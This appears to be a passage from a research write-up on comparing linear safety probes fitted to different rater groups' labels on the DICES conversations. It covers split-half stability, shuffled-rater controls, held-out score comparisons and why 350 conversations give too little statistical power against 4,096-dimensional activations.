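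Split-half agreement shows how stable each direction is. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), most directions had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91, but some for emotion and spatial relations ranged from only 0.45 to 0.84. If a group's direction were as unstable as the weakest of these, a cosine of 0.5 between it and another group's direction would mean little. Split-half agreement isn't enough by itself, though, because the two groups' probes share much of their noise.

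Shuffling the raters controls for the shared noise. The researchers would assign all the raters at random to two new groups of the original sizes, recalculate the labels, refit both probes and record the angle between them. After doing this 1,000 times, they could check whether the real groups' angle was larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The real groups might still have a larger angle only because they disagree about more conversations than the shuffled groups do. Relabelling the same number of conversations at random, as in the theory section, would show whether the disputed ones have anything in common.

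Finally, the researchers would compare the probes' scores on disputed conversations held out of training. For each conversation, they would subtract the standardised score of group B's probe from that of group A's, then do the same with the share of raters in each group who voted "unsafe". If the probes have learned the groups' standards, the two differences should rise and fall together. The researchers should also report each probe's classifications at its own threshold, because standardised scores hide differences in overall strictness.

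### Why 350 conversations are too few

DICES suits this experiment, but its smaller set has only 350 conversations, while each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Suppose groups A and B agree that 100 of the conversations are unsafe and 210 are safe, but A calls the other 40 unsafe and B calls them safe. As in the earlier example, let each number have a standard deviation of 1 and the means of the conversations they agree are safe and unsafe be 4 apart.

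The two probes' training sets differ only in the labels of the 40 disputed conversations. With only 40 examples, the estimated mean of the disputed activations is about 10 (√(4,096/40)) from the true mean, more than twice the distance between the clear classes. This error enters A's direction with a plus sign and B's with a minus sign, so it makes the two directions less similar even if the disputed conversations have nothing in common.

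The table compares two cases. In the first, the disputed conversations are halfway between the clear classes and share no other feature, so the true directions are identical. In the second, they also share a feature that moves them 3 units at right angles to the line between those classes, so the true directions differ by 21 degrees. The proportions of clear and disputed conversations stay the same throughout.

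| Conversations | Numbers per activation | Expected angle with no real turn | Expected angle with a real turn of 21° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 4,096 | 35° | 36° |
| 3,500 | 4,096 | 21° | 28° |
| 35,000 | 4,096 | 8° | 22° |
| 350 | 128 | 13° | 24° |

With 350 conversations, a real turn of 21 degrees would barely change the observed angle. The last row shows the benefit of compressing the activations to 128 numbers, as *Readable, Faithful, Used* does before fitting its probe. That row assumes the compression keeps everything useful, but it could discard the feature that the disputed conversations share. Real activations vary less evenly than the table assumes, so the problem may be less severe than the first row suggests.

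Scores on the disputed conversations would be uncertain too. If A were stricter on 20 of them and B on the other 20, a probe that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of samples. Failing to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence that the groups' probes agree. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) makes a similar point about bias probes, whose performance depends on the sample size and how many inputs contain relevant evidence, as well as the model.

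Researchers could first try the experiment with language models as raters, which can label tens of thousands of conversations cheaply. Alice and Bob from Oesterling and colleagues' test would be a good starting point because they differ in a known way, about weapons and drugs. The researchers could then find out how many conversations it takes to detect that difference before recruiting people.
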